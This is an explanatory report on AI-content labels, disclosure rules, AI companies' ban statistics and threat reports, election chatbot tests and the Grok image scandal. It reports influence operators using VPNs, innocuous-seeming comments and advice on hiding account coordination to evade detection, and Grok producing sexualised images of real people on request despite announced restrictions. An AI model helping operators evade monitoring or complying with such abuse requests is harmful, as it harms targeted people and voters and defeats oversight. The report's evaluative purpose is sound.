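The label made the same text seem slightly less accurate to participants but did not change their opinion of the policy. It also did not make them more worried about online news in general, which is encouraging because critics fear that labels will spread distrust. The effect on perceived accuracy was smaller among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, and Wang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity with the technology caused part of it. They did their fieldwork in mid-2024, so the effect may be smaller today.

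An American experiment also found that labels did not change how persuasive messages were. More than 1,500 participants read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes, with labels attributing them to AI or to a human expert. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that most participants believed the labels, and that the messages moved their views by almost 10 points regardless of the label.

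These results do not necessarily mean that the labels failed. The strength of an argument for paying student athletes depends on its reasons, not on who wrote it, so readers can sensibly believe the label and still accept the argument. A fake confession is different because it has no value as evidence once the viewer knows that nobody confessed. Readers can learn a persuasive text's origin from a label, but labels are a poor defence against a campaign that uses AI to mass-produce persuasive messages.

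### Effects on true claims and unlabelled posts

Most of the experiments above tested labels on one post at a time. In a feed, labels can also make unlabeled posts look authentic, as Senator Becker feared.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI labels affect people's judgment of claims in social media posts. The 1,354 participants, from the United States and the EU, each judged the claims in 24 simulated posts. Half of the posts had real photographs and half had AI-generated images, and half of the claims paired with each type of image were true. One group of participants saw no labels. A second saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image. A third group saw posts in which one in three images was mislabeled, so some real photographs carried a label and some AI images did not.

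Participants seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and, to some extent, a missing label as a sign that it was true, rather than thinking more carefully about every post. They rejected 84.9% of the false claims with AI images when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. The study reports the other effects as regression coefficients, which correspond to roughly the following changes for a typical participant and post.

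| Image and claim | Change in correct judgements when labels were in use |
|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | Up about 3 percentage points |
| AI image, true claim | Down about 5 points |
| Real photograph, false claim | Down about 3 points |
| Real photograph, true claim | No clear change |

Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, but the difference was tiny and barely statistically significant. The difference also depends on the experiment's equal mix of the four kinds of post. The researchers had to write the true claims for AI images because they found too few on fact-checking sites, and they think the effect on real news is probably minimal for now. The loss on real photographs is more worrying, because AI labels won't flag a genuine picture with a false caption.

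About 76% of participants who saw the labels wanted them on real platforms, but participants did not trust the labels completely. In the group where every label was correct, 67% still said they had noticed AI images without a label.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan found a weaker form of the same side effect. Their participants saw six AI images and six real news photographs, and in the two groups that saw labels, three of the six AI images were labelled. Exposure to labels raised belief in the unlabelled images by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth the size of a label's direct effect.

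The increase was clear only for the real photographs. For unlabelled AI images it was about half as large and could be due to chance, although the study was too small to establish that the increase differed between the two kinds of image. All the real photographs showed real events, so greater belief in them made participants more accurate. The study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues included photographs with false claims and this one did not, which may explain why the side effect looks more harmful in their results.

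The German figures allow a rough estimate of how many fakes a platform has to label before labels do more good than harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered belief in an image by about 0.09, and exposure to labels raised belief in the average unlabelled image by 0.019. If unlabelled fakes gain that much, labels reduce overall belief in fakes only when their coverage exceeds:

0.019 / (0.019 + 0.09) ≈ 17%

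The threshold is about 11% with the smaller gain (0.011) that Pawelczyk and colleagues measured for unlabelled AI images alone. Roughly a third of the deepfakes that researchers found in risk-related searches in August 2026 had a label, well above both thresholds. Science Feedback found labels on 16.5% of AI-generated misinformation in four European countries, which is close to the higher threshold. The calculation assumes that all fakes are equally harmful and popular, and that the gain stays the same at any level of label coverage. However, people may trust unlabelled posts more as labels become common.

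Other studies have had mixed results on side effects. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi found no increase in belief in unlabelled news headlines. In a Chinese experiment, Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang had 433 people rate social media posts on food safety and disease. AI labels lowered trust in true posts and raised it in false ones, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. In the image experiments, labels lowered belief in false claims. Labels may therefore work differently on written health advice than on pictures, so results for one may not apply to the other.

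### TikTok's disclosure rule

Studies of real disclosure rules avoid the artificial setting of a survey, but they measure engagement and money instead of belief. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared audience responses to TikTok posts before and after the platform made creators disclose AI-generated content. The data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*.

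Engagement fell when AI use was disclosed. How much it fell is less certain, because the usual figure of 7–8% fewer likes comes from a summary in a marketing newsletter, Carney's *“Made With AI” Can Tank Engagement*. The newsletter shares its name with one of the researchers.

In a comparison of real posts, labeled videos may get less engagement for reasons other than the label. Creators who follow a disclosure rule may make less popular videos than those who ignore it, and their audiences may change over the same months. The study therefore included eight preregistered experiments, which also found that disclosure reduced engagement. These results make it more likely that disclosure caused at least part of the loss on TikTok, but they can't confirm how large that part was.

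The experiments also tested why people lost interest. Carney and colleagues rule out worries about quality, wariness of artificial content and a general dislike of AI as explanations. Disclosure weakened viewers' one-sided emotional bond with the creator, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. This may explain why the "AI-generated" label did not change intentions in the American survey experiments. Those participants saw a screenshot of a single post, so they had little opportunity to form a bond.

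### Kickstarter's disclosure rule

The crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to explain their use of AI in August 2023. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) analysed 35,832 projects from before and after the change. After the rule began, funding for AI projects fell by 39.8% relative to other projects, and their number of backers fell by 23.9% relative to other projects. Because the analysis uses logarithms, these figures describe a typical project, not the total money raised.

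A project counted as an AI project if its title or description contained a term such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT", whether or not its creator had disclosed AI use. About 5,300 projects across both periods qualified, but only 1,220 disclosed AI use after the rule began. The 39.8% is therefore the change for AI projects as a group under the rule, and the effect on a project that disclosed AI use could be larger or smaller.

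Funding for AI projects and other projects had followed similar trends in the year before the rule, which supports the comparison. Still, anything else that turned backers against AI projects from August 2023 would appear in the results as an effect of the rule. Generative AI was spreading quickly at the time, and a wave of hasty AI projects or a change in public opinion could also have put backers off.

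The content of a disclosure also mattered. Among projects after the rule, those that said AI had produced most of the work did worse than those that used it in a supporting role. Losses were smaller when the explanation was specific and candid, and larger when it was very enthusiastic. In four online experiments that supported these patterns, people doubted the competence of creators who relied heavily on AI and suspected those with overly positive disclosures of exaggerating AI's contribution.

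### Lower engagement and the cost of honesty

Neither TikTok's 7–8% nor Kickstarter's 39.8% measures a reduction in deception. A viewer can like a video they know is fake, or believe a fake and scroll past it. On TikTok, likes fell on posts whose creators had followed the disclosure rule. Many of those creators may never have intended to deceive anyone, and undisclosed fakes could have kept all their likes.

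The losses may still be a sign that disclosure helped backers. Some backers prefer to pay for human work, and Kickstarter's rule lets them act on that preference. If they would have regretted funding a project that relied on AI, disclosure benefits them even though the creator loses money. To find out, researchers would have to ask backers whether they understood how each project used AI and were satisfied with their choice.

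The penalty also gives creators a reason to hide their use of AI. If a label reduces a post's likes by 7.5%, and the platform detects and labels a third of undisclosed AI posts, creators who disclose lose 7.5% of their likes on each AI post, while those who don't lose 2.5% on average. Creators would therefore get more likes by not disclosing, unless the platform punishes concealment or gets much better at detecting it. If creators who now disclose stop doing so, fewer AI posts will carry labels and a missing label will become more misleading.

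In an interview for *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), a creator of finance and economics posts for Instagram admitted using AI to extend images without disclosing it. The creator considered the edits minor and feared that viewers would see a label, assume that AI had made the whole post and scroll past. The interviews included only two creators, so they don't show how common this motive is. The paper also cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

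More detailed labels could reduce the penalty. The TikTok study found that disclosures that signal greater effort by the creator can limit the loss of engagement. LeeYouk built a prototype in which creators mark the parts of an image that AI changed and explain why, and tested it with 15 creators and 15 viewers. The creators said it helped them explain their decisions precisely. The viewers used the explanations to judge posts, but approving of a disclosure did not consistently lead them to trust the content. Such a system gives honest creators a better reason to disclose, but deceptive ones can still leave the form blank or lie in it.

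## Usage policies and voluntary pledges

AI companies set usage policies to try to stop customers from producing harmful content, whereas platforms use labels to inform people about content that already exists.

### From a written ban to a closed account

A company typically enforces its policy in five steps.

1. It publishes a list of banned uses, such as fraud or covert political campaigns.
2. It trains its model to refuse requests for them.
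3. It runs filters, which are separate programs that check prompts and answers and block some of them.
4. It monitors accounts for patterns that no single request would reveal.
5. It warns, suspends or bans the account holder, who can usually appeal.

Outsiders can read the policy and test refusals by sending banned requests and counting how many are refused, though they usually can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped a request. People can sometimes get past both by disguising what they want, so a test with plainly worded requests will overstate the protection against a determined user. Outsiders can't see monitoring. Banned users know about their own bans, but everyone else depends on the totals the company chooses to publish.

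OpenAI's threat report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) shows why monitoring matters. It describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so the operators used VPNs to hide their location. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but it wrote comments blaming data centres for rising electricity bills, which the operators posted while posing as Americans. The violation was the operators' coordination and use of false identities. The comments themselves expressed a view that many real Americans hold, so a filter that checked them one at a time would have had no basis for blocking them.

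### Anthropic's ban totals

Anthropic publishes its enforcement totals every six months. The latest totals, in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), cover January to June 2026. The earlier figures come from *Platform Security* (2025) and the August 2025 and January 2026 versions of the current page.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
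| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic's page does not explain the jump or break the bans down by offence.

Many of these bans may have little to do with harm. In August 2025, the page listed only usage policy violations as grounds for a ban. Since January 2026, it has also listed breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions. According to Anthropic's help page, the company may ban someone for creating an account in an unsupported location, and such a ban could count the same as one for fraud. It is unclear whether Anthropic started counting these bans in January or had counted them all along.

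The appeals are more informative. The share of appeals against Anthropic's bans that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%, which could mean more mistaken bans or more generous reviewers. Only 0.4% of all bans were overturned, but that isn't the error rate, because there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic would have banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake in six months. That is probably far too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The published figures are compatible with anywhere from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand wrongful bans.

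### What a rise in bans can mean

Suppose an AI company has a million users, 0.5% of them break its rules, and the company catches and bans a fifth of those, or 1,000 accounts. The next year it bans 2,000. The table lists three possible reasons for the increase.

| | Users | Rule-breakers | Share caught | Banned | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 4,000 |
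| Second year, more misuse | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Second year, better detection | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 40% | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Second year, more users | 2,000,000 | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The safeguard has improved only if detection has improved. In the other two cases, twice as many rule-breakers go uncaught as before, but the company could announce the same doubling of bans in all three. A new filter that bans innocent people would also raise the number of bans.

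To tell these apart, an outsider would need the number of active accounts, an estimate of how many rule-breakers the company misses, and the reasons for the bans. They would also need the number of people behind the accounts, because one spammer can open thousands. Anthropic publishes its ban totals without any of this information.

Anthropic has published a rate for election-related misuse. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations in Anthropic's consumer app were about elections or voting, and about 0.002% of conversations contained requests that broke the company's election rules.

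If that last share applies to the whole sample, it is about five conversations. With so few, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from roughly a third of the published figure to more than double it. The rate is also much higher among conversations about elections, at about one in 250, than among all conversations, at one in 50,000. Anthropic's software also counted only the violations it recognised, and an operation like the one with the electricity comments might have looked like ordinary political writing.

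Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that misuse had remained rare. By Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations in the app were about elections or voting, ten times the share in the earlier sample. Even if the same proportion of election conversations involved misuse as before, the number of violations would therefore have grown considerably.

### OpenAI's case studies

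OpenAI's threat reports describe individual operations in detail. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Like the number of bans, this count depends on how hard the company looks and what it chooses to report. The June 2026 report does not give the number of accounts in either Chinese group.

Case studies can include an estimate of the harm, which ban totals lack. OpenAI put the June operations in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates influence campaigns by how far they spread, because most of the posts had little or no visible engagement. The estimate is OpenAI's own, but the posts were public and the report reproduces some of them, so other researchers can check part of it.

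The operations that OpenAI exposed in October were more successful. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), operators wrote in internal reports that news outlets had picked up their false stories, and that a member of the European Parliament had responded to one. Operators have an incentive to exaggerate to their bosses, but OpenAI found that stories placed in established media seemed to reach a wider audience than fake social media accounts. These stories had already appeared in the news before OpenAI announced the bans.

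It is also unclear how much losing their accounts hindered the operators. One Russian campaign ran a fake research organisation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the organisation's published material appeared to be original work by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. That part of the campaign could continue without ChatGPT.

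An operator can also switch to another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that some operators already use several AI models at different stages of their work. Detection depends partly on other companies. OpenAI started investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Measuring a ban's effect would require following the operation across platforms afterward to see whether its output fell.

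### Scoring the White House commitments

Companies enforce usage policies against their customers, but no one was assigned to check whether the companies kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The security pledge, for example, became three indicators, including whether the company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.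 The disagreements came largely from the commitments' vague wording.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, had the lowest, at 13%.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but only 17% is consistent with the individual companies' scores.) The next lowest score was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

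A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, so a company could guard its model weights well, publish nothing about it and score zero. Wang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that full disclosure could weaken security. They argue that companies could still reveal more, because at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the security indicators.

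A high score can also overstate what companies do. Watermarking and provenance had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or images received the points automatically. Among the eight that did make them, the average was still 84%. Yet only 38% of the image generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues surveyed added any machine-readable mark. The two studies covered different groups of companies, but they also used different evidence. The scores were based on companies' documents, while Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded images and checked them for the mark.

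Neither kind of score measures whether the commitments changed anything. The companies that signed first generally scored higher, and Wang, Huang and colleagues suspect that these companies' practices already matched the commitments better.

### The Munich election accord

In February 2024, technology companies signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI content in elections. The signatories, eventually 27, agreed to eight commitments, including detecting such content, labelling it and being open with the public about their efforts. The accord did not set common measures of progress or provide for outside audits of the results.

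A year later, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute in New York, reviewed what the signatories had reported. Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) draws on three opportunities that the companies had to report:

- a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, which 85% of them answered;
- a progress update on the accord's website in September 2024, which fewer than half provided;
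- a request from the Brennan Center in December 2024, which 12 companies answered.

Only six companies used all three: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. On average, the companies' responses addressed 66% of the commitments.

The reviewers then rated each company on each commitment as met, partly met, or not reported, and took the best rating from the three opportunities. Many answers were too vague to count as more than partly met. X, for example, wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not say what those teams did. Google gave Warner a more specific answer, which mentioned its contribution of 25 million euros to a fact-checking fund.

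The top rating was "commitment met per self-report". The Brennan Center's methods appendix (2025) explains that the reviewers assumed good faith and did not check the claims against outside information, so the review is an audit of the companies' reporting. The Brennan Center also notes that there is no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation decided a major election in 2024. Crediting the accord for this would require an estimate of what would have happened without it.

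### Did chatbots send voters to official sources?

Anyone can test some of the AI companies' election pledges by asking a chatbot how to vote. In early 2024, a group called the AI Democracy Projects put voters' questions to five chatbots and judged about half of the answers inaccurate. The companies replied that their products refer users to official sources, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘Scary’: Officials concerned for role AI can play in elections*. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the test was limited because it used the companies' APIs, which are interfaces for software developers, rather than the apps that voters use.

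The companies made more specific promises for the US midterms of November 2026. According to a comparison by Tech Policy Press, Anthropic said it would show a banner sending voters to TurboVote, a non-partisan service run by the non-profit Democracy Works, and Google mentioned direct links to official resources. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reported that by 20 October ChatGPT was using Democracy Works' data on deadlines and polling places and adding links to official sources.

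States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports the most direct test of referrals. In January and February 2026, the organisation collected 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search, mostly about voting in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. It checked whether each answer mentioned the state's official election website.

| System | Answers that mentioned the official site |
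|---|---|
| ChatGPT, where to vote | 88% |
| ChatGPT, all other questions | 34% |
| ChatGPT, overall | 39% |
| Google AI, written summaries | 56% |
| Google AI, lists of links only | 0% |

ChatGPT almost always referred people to the official site when they asked for their nearest polling place, probably because it had no way of knowing the answer. It seldom did so when it could write a plausible answer itself. None of the answers contained a factual error, but 89% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete.

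Google's referral rate of zero slightly understates how well it directed voters to official sources. During the study, Google began to replace its written summaries on election questions with lists of links. These lists included an average of 1.6 links to state government sites, but no text telling voters which source was the official one. Test results can also become outdated quickly. Google's rate fell from 56% to zero within days, without any announcement that a safeguard had changed. OpenAI's figure is dated too, because the test took place months before the company announced that its Democracy Works data was live.

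Other tests measured whether the answers were right. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions for each of ten states in June, in English and Spanish. Of the answers to ordinary voters' questions in English, 71% were accurate and complete. The rest were incomplete, outdated or wrong, and 12% of all English answers could have seriously misled a voter. In Spanish, 55% were accurate and complete. The models did much better with questions built on false claims about elections, and none endorsed such claims more than 4% of the time in English.

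The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the average American voter might have received better answers. They also used the API for every model except Meta's.

The largest test, which continued into the final weeks of the campaign, covered more than 150,000 answers from seven AI products (Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, 2026). In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*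 (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of an NPR report.

The Washington Post asked chatbots for 3,000 voter guides. The chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an address nearly 48% of the time, and when they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time, so they gave the right district in about 41% of cases. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, presents the 48% as an error rate, although it excludes the cases where the chatbots named the wrong district. A chatbot that says it can't find a district does less damage than one that names the wrong one, especially if it sends the voter to an official source.

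Anthropic's promise to show a banner beside Claude's answers went largely untested. Claude could give a wrong deadline without Anthropic breaking that promise. States United described the banner but did not test Claude. De la Fuente and colleagues used Claude through the API, which returns only the answer. The October findings from Innovating for the Public Good cover errors and citations but not how often the banner appeared. In a heading of its own post-election review, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "pointed people to reliable sources", a claim that would need to be supported by the number of people who followed the banner.

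Harm to voters was probably limited because few of them asked chatbots about the election. Wilkins cites an October Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of voters said they had used a chatbot for election information. If each of them had asked one question about how to vote and 5.9% of the answers were potentially misleading, about one in 210 voters would have received such an answer. Some of those voters would have checked the answer elsewhere. But the survey question was about chatbots, and many more people read the AI summaries above search results.

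### What companies keep confidential

Companies have a good reason not to publish everything about enforcement. Methodical operators would use a published list of the signals that trigger a ban to avoid detection. One of the Chinese operators in OpenAI's June report uploaded to ChatGPT a work report that analysed Facebook's groups, advertising tools and reporting mechanisms. It recommended backup accounts and ways to hide the accounts' coordination from Facebook.

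This argument is a much stronger reason to withhold detection methods than to withhold totals. Knowing the number of active accounts, or how many bans were for fraud and how many were for living in a country where the service isn't offered, would not help a scammer evade detection. Companies may have commercial reasons to withhold these figures.

Answering some questions requires access to confidential information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many safety details should stay secret, but argue that the public is right to distrust companies that check "their own homework". They propose that independent auditors see the private information and publish only their conclusions.

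An auditor with that access could resolve much of the uncertainty about what the ban totals mean. The auditor could review random samples of banned accounts to see how many bans were mistaken, including those nobody appealed, and of open accounts to see how much misuse the company misses. In the invented example above, 10,000 open accounts would include about 40 rule-breakers in the first year. In the second year, there would be about 80 if misuse had doubled, 30 if detection had improved and 40 if the company had only gained users. The auditor would need a larger sample to distinguish 30 from 40 reliably, and would also need strict privacy rules for reading people's conversations.

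An auditor with access to only one company's records still could not tell where banned users go next. Tracking them would require data from several AI companies and social media platforms, and even then the auditor would lose track of some operators who ran an openly available model on their own computers.

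## Restrictions announced after public harm

Companies also add restrictions after a product has publicly harmed people, and outsiders can then compare the product before and after the change. The largest recent case involves Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social media platform X. Users can ask Grok's account on X to edit a photograph, and it posts the result publicly.

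### X's restrictions on Grok's images

xAI added image editing to Grok in December 2025. Users soon began asking it to undress or sexualise photographs of real women and children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, describe most of the events that followed.

- 31 December 2025: Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In the nine days from then, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.
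- 8 January 2026: X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The separate Grok app still made pictures for people without a subscription, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).
- 14 January: X announced that it would no longer let anyone, including subscribers, use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. It also announced further limits in unspecified places where such content is illegal.

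The argument for the subscription limit was that X holds paying users' card details and could, in theory, identify someone who misused the tool. Victims, regulators and experts told Fortune (2026) that the limit did not solve the problem. On 22 January, Conger and colleagues reported that, despite the announced restrictions, users could still make sexual images in private on Grok's app and website.

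### How many images Grok made

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted over 11 days from 29 December. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised and judged that 101 of those probably showed children. CCDH estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in those 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces these figures.

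Because the sample is so large, the first estimate has a sampling error of only about 30,000 images. The second is based on 101 images, so sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

CCDH's definition of a sexualized image matters more for interpreting its estimates than the sampling error does. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. The definition did not consider consent, so the 3 million may include images of invented people and photographs that users edited of themselves. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes the 23,000 as a minimum number of child sexual abuse images. However, CCDH's number is a central estimate under a broader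 definition, and some of those images may not meet the legal definition.

The New York Times separately estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. It ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to identify sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. Its estimate differs from CCDH's partly because CCDH also counted men and children.

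### Tests after the restrictions

In a sample of more than 20,000 Grok images on X from late December and 1 January, 53% showed people in minimal attire, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). Its follow-up, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), reports that the share was below 10% by 13–14 January. Grok was also producing fewer images by then, so the total number showing people in minimal attire fell by a larger proportion than the share did.

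This comparison shows a large improvement on X but not what caused it. The second measurement coincided with the 14 January announcement, so the drop could be due to the subscription limit, filters that X had switched on before announcing them, or fading interest. Filters probably played a part, because Conger and colleagues found that Grok was by then ignoring most requests for images of women in bikinis.

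Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and the United Kingdom tested the Grok chatbot. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and told Grok that the people shown had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and 29 of 43 attempts two weeks later.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or near-identical request, so other companies' safeguards could already block this kind of request. X and xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, and xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

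Later evidence from X comes from *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), which sampled about two million public conversations with Grok. The researchers could examine 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human annotator confirmed that in 1,526 of those a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied.

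| Test | Dates in 2026 | Where | What the share measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Grok's account on X | Images showing people in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| Reuters | 14–16 January | Grok chatbot | Attempts that produced a sexualised image | 82% |
| Reuters | 27–28 January | Grok chatbot | Attempts that produced a sexualised image | 67% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Grok's account on X | Image conversations in which Grok sexualised a real person on request | 3% |

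The AI Forensics and Reuters results come from the same week and can both be right. The two organizations tested different parts of the product and measured different rates. AI Forensics measured the share of all users' images that were revealing, while Reuters measured how often Grok complied with deliberate requests for abusive images.

Suppose users make 1,000 image requests, 20 of them abusive, and the tool fulfils 16 of the abusive requests and all the others. A tester would report a failure rate of 80%, while only 1.6% of the images would be abusive. The failure rate matters most to a person someone has chosen to target. The share of abusive images is a better guide to how common the abuse is, if the total number of images is also known.

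The fall from 82% to 67% in Reuters' test may mean xAI improved its filters between the two rounds, or it may be due to chance or to differences between the two sets of requests. xAI did not say whether it had changed anything. As with Google's election answers, the results may hold only for the days of the test.

The 3% figure shows that the restrictions on X's public account did not stop the abuse, but not how much they reduced it, because CCDH and AI Forensics used much broader definitions for their baselines. The true share may also have been somewhat higher, because Fontana and colleagues could not check another 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available. X may have removed some of them. If all the missing images had been abusive, the share would have been 5.8%.

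Abusive images appeared throughout the five weeks. The 1,526 confirmed cases involved 839 users, of whom 170 requested such images more than once and accounted for 56% of the cases. Nine users accounted for a fifth. Banning those nine at the start would have prevented about 300 cases, unless they had opened new accounts.

Outsiders can't run a test like Reuters' for images of children. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that deliberately generating child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States, even for safety testing, and that only law enforcement may test models for this ability. AI Forensics could therefore only look for images other people had already made. On 19 January it was still finding Grok images of people who appeared to be minors, and it reported them to the French authorities.

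### What regulators have found

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January. In February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The investigation therefore covers X but not xAI as the provider of the separate Grok app.

Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023, updated since) describes research on X and on Grok within X in February and March 2026, using Ofcom's own accounts. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives no results from that research. In its latest update, on 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had not yet decided whether X broke the law.

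The European Commission's own investigation, announced on 26 January, was still open in early December. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. X did not assess Grok in any of them, and in one it classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the law already required X to include Grok, and doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing existing ones.

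An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which remove clothing from pictures of people, took effect in the first week of December 2026. Minnesota also passed a ban, and xAI sued in July to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), who condemns such tools, agrees with xAI that Minnesota's law is too broad.

### Limits for minors using chatbots

Restrictions for teenagers followed lawsuits and press reports about chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or engaged in sexual conversations with minors. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025 and began using age prediction in January 2026. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025 and said in January 2026 that it would pause teenagers' access to them.

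These measures can fail at different points. Parental controls work only if a parent sets them up and the teenager keeps using the linked account. Age prediction has to identify the user as a teenager, and the chatbot then has to behave differently. A complete ban can keep teenagers off one service while they move to another.

*Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) points out that safeguards for minors do not activate if an age-prediction system classifies the user as an adult. Making the system more cautious restricts more adults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the system correctly identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would leave 10 minors unprotected and restrict 45 adults.

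The same paper identifies three ways a test of age estimation can go wrong. The recording that reaches the model may differ from the one the tester sent. The company may be running a different model from the one the tester meant to test. The model's yes-or-no answer to whether the speaker is a child may contradict its estimate of the speaker's age, so a tester who asks for only one of these could pass a system that would fail on the other.

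*SAFE-Teen* (2026) describes an experiment on how chatbots behave once they are told a user's age. The researchers simulated 32,555 conversations about mental health between teenagers and 18 chatbots. In about half of them, an instruction told the chatbot that the user was 13 to 17 years old and that it should prioritise teen safety and encourage support from trusted people. All other settings stayed the same, so the experiment can isolate the effect of the instruction.

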